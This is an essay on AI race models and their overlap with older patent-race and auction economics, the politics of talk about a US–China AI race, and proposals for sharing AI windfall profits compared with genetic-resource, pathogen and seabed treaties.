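The trailing firm, B, competes if it has a chance to leapfrog the leader, A. That can happen when the research has several stages and B might finish the first one earlier, or when A learns of B's progress only after a delay. As the delay shrinks, B gives up. Good information about rivals can therefore end a race, and a leader without a rival can be more careful. This assumes that a firm that quits can't come back, so a real leader might not be able to relax as much. In the 2013 model, however, no competitor can be deterred, because staying in the race is free.

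Economists generally expected competition to be fiercest between evenly matched firms. Christopher Harris and John Vickers found this in the 1980s, and firms in their models tended to reduce their effort when they fell far behind. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had people play patent races in a laboratory and found that they made the most effort when tied. The result is similar in the 2013 model when capabilities are public, since the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, which makes a narrow lead dangerous.

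Hörner's *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (2004) models two firms that innovate repeatedly, with no finishing line. They invest most when one is far enough ahead to try to secure a lasting lead, or when one is behind and fears that its rival will get away. Dafoe cited this paper against the idea that close races are the most dangerous. AI developers, which release one model after another, look more like Hörner's firms than like teams in a race that ends with a single invention. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also supports Hörner's result about firms that are behind. Participants often chose the faster, unsafe option even where their risk of losing everything could be as high as 90 per cent.

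### A partial reinvention

The private-information result at full enmity meets the definition of reinvention, unlike Dafoe's agenda or *Frontier AI Regulation*. It is the same as Vickrey's result, including the assumption of uniformly distributed values, and the 2013 report doesn't mention him. The result was also in standard auction textbooks, although someone searching for work on arms races might not have recognised it there.

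A conversation at Oxford would probably have been enough to discover the patent-race literature. When the report came out, Paul Klemperer, a leading auction theorist, was a professor there, and John Vickers was the head of a college. Patent races were also a well-studied subject. Loury's article has 566 citations in one economics index. In 1989 Rasmusen abandoned *A Theory of Rivalry*, a paper that modeled whether the leader or the follower tries harder, because there were already too many papers like it.

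Most of the rest isn't reinvention. No patent-race model gives *s* = μ/(*en*), and trading safety for speed is a different decision from choosing how much to spend on research. The idea that competitors go faster than they would jointly choose is older, but the 2013 report uses it as a starting point and doesn't present it as new.

The older work would have changed the conclusion about information more than the other conclusions. Vickrey's result explains much of the difference between private and public information, and Fudenberg and colleagues described a case where seeing a rival's progress makes the race less intense. Someone who had read both would have been less willing to recommend secrecy. They would still have worried about racing, because Loury gives an independent reason to expect too much of it.

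### Race models after 2013

Researchers began to reconnect the two literatures in 2018, when Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri modelled the race for general AI as an all-pay contest. Because each team pays for its research even if it loses, only the most competitive teams take part. They concluded that the number of serious competitors would probably stay small. Their model corrects the 2013 model's assumption of free entry. The small number of frontier developers since then fits their prediction.

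*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper from GovAI, contrasted its approach with the literature on patent races. Stafford and Trager wanted a model in which states build up knowledge over time, can respond to each other, and all suffer from accidents. They also let the leader share discoveries. A leader could offer to pay a laggard to stop racing, but the laggard wouldn't accept, because the leader would have no reason to keep paying once it was far enough ahead. If the leader shares technology instead, the laggard stays close enough to threaten to race again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the bargain. They modeled this bargain on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power.

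Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, published the same year, presents a related model in which states can learn more about a risky technology by waiting.

Drew Fudenberg, the first author of the 1983 paper, helped create the theory of patent races and by 2026 was working on AI. He wrote two papers with Andrew Koh, and they thanked Dafoe for help with the second. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh cite Loury, Harris and Vickers, and the journal version of the 2013 model. They explain that their model differs from older patent-race models because research creates a disaster risk that all firms share.

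They also reach a different conclusion about information. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a firm that breaks a pause can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so pauses are harder to sustain. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), their first paper, two firms that immediately see each other stop will both stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly enough, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Even here, transparency doesn't always help, because when firms only half trust each other, finding out faster can tempt each to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

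These papers don't refute the 2013 result, which was about the effect of knowing capabilities before making a single choice of safety level. But developers make many choices over several years and can respond to what they see, so the newer models are a better guide to whether developers should disclose their progress.

### A catastrophe that falls on everyone

The shared disaster is the feature of AI race models most likely to be new. In a patent race, a failed project costs its owner money and may even help competitors. Some AI race models also limit the harm to the party that fails. In *To regulate or not* (2019), for instance, only the player who ignores safety bears the risk.

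In the 2013 model, teams are less careful when they also suffer from a rival's disaster, because staying behind a careless rival then doesn't protect them. With two teams, μ = 1/2, *e* = 1/2 and no information, both teams choose *s* = 1/2, and half of all races end in disaster. If a failed AI instead hurts only the team that built it, and the other team still gets 1/2, overtaking the rival is worth *s* − 1/2 instead of *s*/2. Setting (*s* − 1/2)/μ equal to 1/*n* gives *s* = 3/4, and the probability of disaster falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

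At full enmity, the change makes no difference because a losing team gets nothing in either case. Every incentive in the most hostile version of the 2013 model therefore also exists in an ordinary auction.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, extends this reasoning. In Tan's model, a player suffers the cost of ruin whether it or its rival deploys first. The cost therefore cancels out of the decision, so a bigger catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. It even widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", where players deploy although they expect a negative payoff.

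Fudenberg and Koh find instead that danger can restrain firms that care only about their own profits. When the hazard is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, racing and pausing are both equilibria, and when the hazard is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Suppose profits would grow by 20 per cent a year if both firms raced, and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. Firms that start level with safety research are then better off keeping pace with it than racing forever if the hazard from racing is above 10 per cent a year.

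The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about the rival. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will continue regardless, so waiting doesn't make anyone safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can see a rival pause and pause in response. A larger catastrophe is a reason for restraint only if restraint makes the catastrophe less likely, which depends largely on whether rivals can observe each other and are willing to stop.

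The size of the prize also matters. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two countries choose between a moratorium and a race in which the winner avoids catastrophe 85 per cent of the time. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*. Suppose the countries are level and the model's uncertainty parameter is 0.1. A country that breaks the moratorium alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent. Its expected payoff is roughly 0.88 − 0.18*W*, compared with 1 − 0.5*W* if it keeps to the moratorium. Each country therefore does better by keeping to the moratorium if *W* is below about 0.39, but with a winner-takes-all prize it does better by breaking it.

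Recent models agree more closely on the effect of adding competitors. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects the arrival of general AI to leave it worse off. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adding labs makes each one race harder if the industry's total hazard at a given level of research stays the same. If each new lab brings its own hazard, individual labs may slow down while total risk still rises, a result much like Loury's.

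Gan also estimates how much of the danger comes from the old problem of competing for a prize and how much from the shared disaster. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs complete this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. A shared limit on research would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the probability to about 4 per cent. These figures depend on a published scenario, so they illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

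If the contest for the prize is removed first, that closes over 90 per cent of the gap between those two probabilities. But this share depends on the order of removal, because a lab that ignores most of the harm it causes also responds more strongly to the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap, or 44 per cent if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is only 25 per cent. So the part that economists had studied for decades is roughly half of the problem. Even that estimate is shaky, because Gan doesn't measure how strongly labs respond to the prize, but sets that response at whatever level makes them spend half their computing power on research.

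Gan's results also suggest that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab, because its rivals slow down only partly in response. In the model, the White House accord's audits can improve safety but don't slow the race, because each lab still chooses how much of its computing power goes into research.

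## Firms, states and the political economy of technology

Models of an AI race assume that the competitors already want to win. Political economists of technology ask how they came to compete: who owns the resources they need, what governments and firms want from each other, and who benefits from calling the contest a race. They also ask what happens after somebody wins, since an invention does little for a country until people there use it.

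In AI, companies own most of the inputs, including much of the research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five large AI companies with six leading American universities. Between January 2020 and March 2025, the companies published fewer than half as many papers on generative AI as the universities, after adjusting for shared authorship, but company papers averaged about 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers. Governments that want the best AI for their armed forces therefore have to deal with these companies, which need permits, contracts and favourable rules from governments.

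### Missiles and memory chips

In the late 1950s many American defence experts believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in intercontinental missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), a 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four missiles, while the United States had about forty. The Army and Navy had doubted the gap, but officials sidelined their objections.

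The Air Force operated the land-based missiles and had given the highest estimates of the Soviet force, which suited its budget. The Army and Navy competed with it for money, so they had their own reasons to give lower estimates, and only satellite photographs showed who was right.

A model of a two-sided race would have described American behaviour fairly well, because Americans acted on what they believed about the Soviets. But they couldn't have learned from the model that their belief was wrong. Something similar had happened with the atomic bomb. Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, just as the Manhattan Project was getting under way. The Bulletin article still defends the scientists who pushed for an American bomb, because they had very little information about the German programme.

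The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the American side of the missile contest in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). A nuclear missile needs only rough accuracy to destroy a city, but it has to land much closer to destroy a missile in a concrete silo. MacKenzie argued that missiles became more accurate because particular groups wanted accuracy and had the money and influence to get it, not simply because technology improves. Makers of navigation systems for airliners used similar technology, but once it was accurate enough they worked on reliability and cost instead.

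The rivalry between the American armed services mattered as much as the rivalry with the Soviet Union. *Response 9*, Downes's student commentary on MacKenzie's book, quotes his conclusion that the people involved typically worried about "not Armageddon, or even the Russians, but getting the job done", as well as about their next contract and their turf. Their work still affected the Russians, because a missile that can hit a silo makes a first strike more tempting.

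In the late 1980s, many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. Japanese firms made about half of the world's computer chips, and American chipmakers won a trade agreement and public research money, partly by arguing that national security depended on them. Japan never overtook the United States. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that commentators had paid too much attention to which country led the new industry and too little to how widely each country used computers. The United States trained more software engineers, and its businesses adopted computers faster.

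If a technology raises output by 20 per cent wherever people use it well, a country that invents it but gets it into only a tenth of its workplaces gains 2 per cent. A country that copies it a few years later but gets it into half of its workplaces gains 10 per cent. The slow spread of computers is at best part of the explanation for what held Japan back, because its financial crash in the early 1990s also contributed.

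Ding's argument is much weaker if the first country to build superintelligence could immediately use it to dominate the others, because they would have no chance to catch up. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that some writers expect this. Others, including the political scientist James Fearon, think that rivals could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Much of the disagreement about AI races is about whether the first country could dominate in this way, and neither the history of chips nor a formal model can settle that.

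### Early AI governance research on firms and states

Several early AI governance researchers did ask about interests and institutions. In 2015, three years before his research agenda, Dafoe published an article on technological determinism in a journal of science and technology studies. He argued that determinists and their critics could both be right, at different scales. Within one industry over a few years, people have real choices, as American manufacturers did when they automated their machine tools. Over a century, economic and military competition between rival states removes many of those choices, because states that reject a useful technology risk losing to those that adopt it. Tokugawa Japan could do without a modern navy for two centuries, but not after American warships arrived in 1853.

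In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of an actual AI race from those of merely talking about one. Developers who believe they are in a race may neglect safety even if no one is racing them. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the language of racing partly reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers. They wanted researchers to describe AI development in ways that would encourage collaboration.

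Jade Leung, a GovAI researcher, studied the politics in the most depth. Her doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), compared the histories of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States. In each case the state needed firms for the newest technology and helped build the industry. As the technology matured, the state tried to stop firms and researchers from spreading it to adversaries. In the 1990s, for instance, American companies could generally export only weakened encryption software. The government dropped most of these limits in 2000, after years of industry pressure.

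Leung predicted that the state would take more control over AI, using tools such as export controls, and that some firms would willingly sell AI to the armed forces. Both predictions have held up. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and the data company Scale AI won a $249 million defence deal the same year, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Leung also expected legislation to constrain AI firms more and more, which has happened in states such as California but much less at the federal level.

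In a 2018 report for FHI on China's AI strategy, Ding rated China's overall AI capacity at about half the American level. Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was far too small to count as an arms race, and that the larger advantages might come from civilian uses. Hatz found that scholars who compare AI with nuclear technology tend to agree that "arms race" is the wrong term for AI competition as a whole, because AI is not a specific weapon.

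Still, this work seems to have shaped the field's agenda less than the race models did. In 2018, Dafoe gave about two pages to international political economy and about seven to international security. He cited the 2013 race model for the claim that racing makes AI systems less likely to share human values. The field did still pay some attention to this work. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper shared a best-paper award, and slides by Dafoe (2019) list a project with Leung and others on how the American government could influence AI companies.

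Part of the reason is probably that formal models are easier to reuse. Anyone can put new numbers into one, whereas Leung had to work through decades of history in three industries. Dafoe also wrote the agenda for readers who prioritized extreme risks, and they may not have cared much which company made the most money. His 2015 article could also have led him toward models, because if competition decides how technology develops in the long run, it makes sense to model competition.

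Leaving firms and states out of the models was an omission rather than a reinvention, because the 2013 report offers no theory of where races come from that could match an older one. The older work was easy to find. *Inventing Accuracy* won two scholarly prizes in 1993, according to the University of Edinburgh. The older work would also have added to the report's conclusions. Armstrong and colleagues found that enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, but they treated enmity as a fixed number. The missile gap suggests that people who profit from a race can increase enmity.

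### Who says there is a race with China

Ó hÉigeartaigh now takes a stronger position than in 2018, calling the idea of a race with China for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". Transformer's article draws on a paper he co-wrote about how American companies have used the idea. In 2017, for example, Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all mental work), and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

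Companies have drawn quite different policies from the same race:

| Who | What they say the race requires | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports to China | Chinese competitors with less computing power |
| Nvidia | Looser controls on chip exports | More customers |
| OpenAI | More data centres and fewer copyright limits on training data | Cheaper inputs |
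| Palantir and Scale AI | More Pentagon spending on AI | Defence contracts |
| The American Edge Project, a policy group that Meta funds | No patchwork of state AI laws | Fewer rules for Meta to follow |

This looks a lot like the armed services' estimates of Soviet missiles. The resemblance doesn't show that anyone is insincere, or settle whether chip controls are a good idea, since the low missile estimates also suited those who made them and turned out to be right.

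Charities also have interests here. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, funded two think tanks that influenced the Biden administration's chip controls. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is also its own main funder. This part of the article is more credible because it reflects badly on that funder.

Some evidence suggests that China is not racing to build AGI. Its main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy, much as Ding would recommend. The government has also made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably need. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

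However, a published plan wouldn't reveal a secret programme, and the heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI. Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese developer Zhipu raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. But American export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, so Chinese firms may be spending little partly because they can't buy the chips they want. Their aims could also change before a foreign government noticed.

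Other writers think the competitive pressure is real, regardless of who benefits from talking about it. Ferguson (2026), a historian, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage warns that rapid development is already leading companies to cut corners. These writers disagree with the sceptics less than it seems. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the race between the United States and China a fiction, but says that mostly American companies are racing to AGI.

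### What companies and officials did in 2025 and 2026

The best evidence of competitive pressure among companies comes from statements that don't improve their public image. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. A company under no competitive pressure would have little reason to include this clause, which applies to American and Chinese rivals alike.

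The research record is weaker evidence. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical use, persuasion and misinformation, and they suspect commercial incentives are the reason. But the figure for universities, which don't sell AI models, was only 6 per cent.

Officials have sometimes used the AI race to justify decisions they had already made. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025, the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which alarmed many Americans. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order, but a model released that day can hardly have been the reason. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the wider pattern a "Regulation Sacrifice",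 in which officials and firms use national security to argue against rules at home. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on the AI race, for instance, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style regulation.

The US government has also acted in ways that don't fit a race to AGI. It authorised exports of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips to China, a decision that Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) treats as a signal of power in the rivalry between the two countries. Officials who believed that the first country to build AGI would dominate the world would be unlikely to sell China the chips to build it.

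The decision makes more sense if winning the AI race means selling American technology abroad. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares this kind of contest to securing oil rather than building nuclear weapons, and Sacks has said that winning means the world runs on American technology. The decision also suits Nvidia, and Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the turn towards exports partly to American technology companies that could no longer increase their profits under the controls.

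The clearest test came in May 2026, when Trump was about to sign an order creating a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release. According to Lawfare, the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks, who had left the White House in March, had called Trump to object. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced models, reportedly made similar calls.

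This is about the strongest public evidence that firms use the argument about a race to stop a rule, though it falls short of proof. But the White House released a version of the order on 2 June, only twelve days later, and in September both men's companies signed the White House accord on safety controls and outside auditors. So the race argument delayed a voluntary scheme but didn't defeat it. It may have done more to prevent binding federal rules, although companies would presumably have opposed those anyway.

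If American developers mostly feel pressure from one another, a binding American rule would relieve much of that pressure without any agreement with China, at least while Chinese developers remain behind. In that case, the argument that competition with China makes such a rule too risky for the United States is weakest when the American lead is large, as it was when Trump made the argument.

Talk of a race could still help bring one about. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of the new American AI Action Plan, which says that the United States is in a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

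## Sharing the gains from AI and from genetic resources

The winner of an AI race could become richer than any company in history, and it would owe nothing to people in countries that never competed. To change that, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020) proposed that AI firms commit by contract, in advance, to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous.

Diplomats had worked on similar bargains since the 1970s. Companies in rich countries were turning plants and microbes from poorer countries into drugs and seeds, and some expected to mine metals from parts of the seabed that nobody owned. Governments wrote treaties to share the gains from both. Most of these treaties have raised very little money, for reasons that also matter for AI.

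### How the windfall clause works

A firm's payment would depend on its annual profit before tax as a share of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues treat a profit of about 1 per cent of GWP or more as a windfall. Their illustrative rates work like income tax brackets, so each rate applies only to the slice of profit inside its bracket. In their example, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060 (in 2010 dollars), when GWP is $268 trillion:

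| Profit as a share of GWP | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488 billion |

The firm gives away just under 10 per cent of its profit. Split equally among ten billion people, that would be about $49 each. Under the same brackets, Saudi Aramco, the most profitable company of 2018, would have owed roughly $250 million on a profit of $111 billion, and Apple, the second most profitable, would have owed nothing.

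O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who would receive the money and sketch three possibilities. Experts could make grants to the projects that do the most for human welfare, a trust could treat everyone alive as an equal beneficiary, or a fund could pay teams to use AI for the United Nations' development goals. They prefer a global scheme to a national tax because a government would spend most of the revenue on its own citizens.

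Firms might sign because the promise would please customers and governments, make it easier to recruit researchers, and make later expropriation less likely. The promise would also cost little. Suppose a firm in 2019 had a 1 per cent chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060, and would then owe $488 billion every year for ever. O'Keefe and colleagues discount this at 10 per cent a year and get a present cost of $649 million. They multiply by 0.9 for each year of delay. The usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion. Either figure is modest for a cost that covers all future years, since Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $414 million that year alone.

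The calculation also shows the proposal's main weakness. A firm that puts its chance of a windfall at 20 per cent faces a cost twenty times as high, so the firms most likely to sign are those that least expect to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise this and conclude that getting signatures is urgent. They also worry that investors would prefer firms that hadn't signed, which would put the more public-spirited firms at a disadvantage in a race. They tentatively suggest letting signatories pay in shares, so that a firm could still offer new investors a prior claim on its profits. They say they are "not very confident" that firms should adopt the clause at all.

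O'Keefe and colleagues looked for precedents in company foundations, Norway's oil fund and contracts for sports stadiums, among other places. None of their 385 endnotes refers to biodiversity law or the seabed. The closest reference is a passing mention of "environmental treaties" as a source of goals for a fund to pursue.

One of their precedents does involve a poor country's resources. The mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, fearing criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government 100 million Belgian francs for social welfare in the colony. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. The Congolese had no part in the decision. Access and benefit-sharing, the rule that biodiversity law later adopted, starts by giving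 the country that has the resource a right to refuse access.

### Consent and payment for genetic resources

For most of the twentieth century, collectors could generally take seeds, plants and soil microbes out of a country without owing it anything. As late as 1983, a United Nations undertaking called plant genetic resources a "heritage of mankind". The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity instead recognised that states have sovereign rights over their natural resources, including the right to decide who gets access to genetic material. In outline, a company that wants a soil fungus has to do the following:

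1. It tells the country's authorities what it plans to do with the fungus and asks for permission. The Convention calls this prior informed consent.
2. It negotiates a contract on "mutually agreed terms", which might include a fee, royalties or training for local scientists.
3. It takes the sample home and makes the agreed payments if it develops a product.

The third step was the weak one, because by then the company was usually beyond the reach of the provider's courts. Under the Nagoya Protocol, which governments adopted in 2010 and took effect in 2014, countries must also require users within their own borders to have obtained consent and a contract where the provider demands them, and check that they have complied at points such as research funding or product approval. The United States, which has the largest biotechnology industry, has joined neither treaty.

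Contracts for sharing the gains from genetic resources have brought in less money than hoped. In 1991 the drug company Merck agreed to pay Costa Rica's National Biodiversity Institute about $1 million, plus royalties on any product, for samples of plants, insects and microbes, but no commercial drug resulted. Such contracts have also brought training and equipment, which are harder to value.

In 1996 the economists David Simpson, Roger Sedjo and John Reid explained why providers could expect so little. They argued that a drug company would pay little for access to one more species, because if many species contain useful compounds, the company can easily replace any one of them, and if very few do, any one species will probably be useless. They calculated that even in western Ecuador, which is exceptionally rich in unique plants, the prospect of new drugs was worth at most about $21 per hectare.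 In 2000 Gordon Rausser and Arthur Small, who assumed that companies know where to search, got a figure over 400 times as high, but later work traced most of the gap to their other assumptions.

Negotiating with each country separately is also expensive. The pedigree of Veery, a widely grown family of wheats, includes 51 parents from 26 countries, so a breeder starting today might need 26 permissions. A separate treaty of 2001 cut the paperwork by placing the main food crops under a single standard contract, but it raised little money because breeders could often find seeds elsewhere or avoid the conditions that made payment compulsory. The treaty's fund received its first sizeable payment from a seed company, about $119,000, in 2018, fourteen years after the treaty took effect.

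### Sequence data and the Cali Fund

Once sequencing became cheap, users found a simpler way to avoid sharing benefits. Scientists routinely publish genetic sequences in free databases, and a laboratory can often synthesise what it needs from the sequence without handling the organism. In 2019 Edward Hammond, writing for the campaign group Third World Network, described how the American company Regeneron had done this for an Ebola treatment, using the published sequence of a strain from a patient in Guinea. A German institute held the virus itself and would have required anyone requesting it to sign a benefit-sharing agreement.

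Tracing each sequence from a database to a product would be very difficult, so in November 2024 the Convention's members, meeting in Cali, Colombia, chose a different approach. They asked companies in sectors that depend on sequence data, such as drugs, cosmetics, seeds and related AI services, to pay 1 per cent of profits or 0.1 per cent of revenue into a common fund. The rate applies to companies that exceed two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profits. A drug company with $50 billion in revenue and $10 billion in profits would pay $50 million based on revenue or $100 million based on profits.

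But the rates are only indicative, and the members agreed that companies "should" pay, not that they must. The fund opened in February 2025. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *The Cali Fund Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026) lists one contribution by the end of 2025, $1,000 from a company called TierraViva AI. After $7 of interest and a $10 administrative fee, the balance was $997.

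Ten months is a short time, and some companies may be waiting to see whether their governments make payment compulsory. Still, a company that pays gets only goodwill in return, because anyone can use the databases without paying.

### Bargaining over pathogens

Influenza is the most successful case. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus with the World Health Organization (WHO) after learning that a foreign company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia might not be able to afford. Vaccine makers need current strains, so withholding them was a serious threat. In 2011 the WHO's members agreed on a system in which companies that use its network of influenza laboratories together contribute $28 million a year and sign contracts to supply vaccines or other help in a pandemic. That sum is small for the drug industry but 28,000 times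 what the Cali Fund received in its first year.

The WHO's members are trying to extend the idea to other diseases. Under the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO 20 per cent of their vaccines, drugs and tests as they produce them during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. But countries can't sign the agreement until they finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing.

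Negotiators missed the first deadline. According to Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, the World Health Assembly voted on 22 May 2026 to extend the talks by a year, and in July the Africa Group and the European Union put forward rival models. Both models include binding contracts and existing sequence databases. They differ on the conditions for sharing samples and data, and on when a company's obligations begin. Another dispute is whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms, with the WHO negotiating the rest company by company. More than 80 states, mostly from Africa and an allied group, had already submitted draft contracts in December 2025.

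Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that even the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential" was still open in September, including whether to add a list of pathogens. The WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published after another round of talks in November, gives the May 2027 assembly as the new target.

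Love (2026) argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that the approach gives providers too little leverage. A company can usually get a pathogen or its sequence from another source, and it may be impossible to prove which one it used. Love would attach the obligations to the approval and sale of the product, where governments have power over manufacturers. The criticism seems right for a virus that has already spread to many countries, but Indonesia's experience suggests that a provider can bargain quite well while it is one of the few sources of something urgently needed. Love's proposal also relies on governments with large markets, most of them rich, to enforce rules that mainly help poorer countries.

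### The seabed as common heritage

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea rests on the opposite principle from the biodiversity convention. In it, governments declared the minerals of the deep seabed "the common heritage of mankind", which no state can own, and created an International Seabed Authority to license mining and share the proceeds.

The original treaty contained profit brackets much like those in the windfall clause. A company that chose to share its profits would have paid 35 per cent of profits up to a 10 per cent return on investment, 42.5 per cent of profits between a 10 and 20 per cent return, and 50 per cent of anything above that. The rates would have risen to between 40 and 70 per cent once the company had recovered its development costs.

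No company ever paid under these brackets. The United States and other industrial countries objected to the treaty's mining terms, which included compulsory technology transfer. In 1994 governments removed both the transfer rule and the brackets, but the United States still didn't join. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law. Within days a company applied to the US government instead of to the Authority, which had not yet licensed any commercial mining.

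### AI proposals and the older record

Firms could choose whether to sign a windfall clause, but it would bind them once they did. That makes it stronger than the Cali Fund, where companies can decide every year not to pay. The closest thing to a test of such a clause is OpenAI's profit cap, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite as a precedent. (OpenAI employed O'Keefe and helped to fund their report.) From 2019, OpenAI's first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond the caps would go to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 the company replaced the caps with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit about 26 per cent of them. The non-profit may receive more this way if OpenAI is very successful, but it would probably receive less if profits reached the extreme levels that the caps were meant for.

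OpenAI could change its caps with the agreement of its investors, its non-profit and the relevant officials, but a windfall clause would let an outside recipient sue for the money. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American courts would enforce such a contract, because judges should assess its cost at the time of signing, when a windfall was unlikely. No leading AI developer appears to have signed a windfall clause.

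Experience with genetic resources supports using profit as the trigger for the windfall clause. It is difficult to prove that a company used a particular sample or sequence, while a listed company has to publish its profits. However, the amount owed under the clause depends heavily on how many firms share the gains. If one firm earns 9 per cent of gross world product (GWP), it owes about 1.6 per cent of GWP. If ten firms earn 0.9 per cent each, the total profit is the same, but together they owe only 0.08 per cent, a twentieth as much. A firm can also keep its profit low by spending its income on new data centres. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest market value as an alternative measure, although a firm might then owe money in a year when it made a loss.

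*Democratising AI* (2023) supports sharing profits partly as compensation for the work and creativity in training data, and it describes the windfall clause as a "middle-ground approach". The comparison with genetic resources largely fails on bargaining power, however, because AI developers don't need any single country's data the way vaccine makers needed Indonesia's virus. A poor country that withheld its data would be in a weaker position than Ecuador with its plants, since a developer could train on data from elsewhere and most of what the country had published would already be in circulation. Some countries do control things that developers can't easily replace, such as the factories that make advanced chips, but these countries are mostly rich.

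Later proposals therefore offer benefits in exchange for something. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) presents sharing resources and technology as a way to persuade countries that have no leading AI companies to join a safety treaty. It draws on a GovAI report from the same year, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Claire Dennis and colleagues, who consider sharing computing power and access to models as well as money. They suggest that leading states might agree to this because it could increase their share of the world market.

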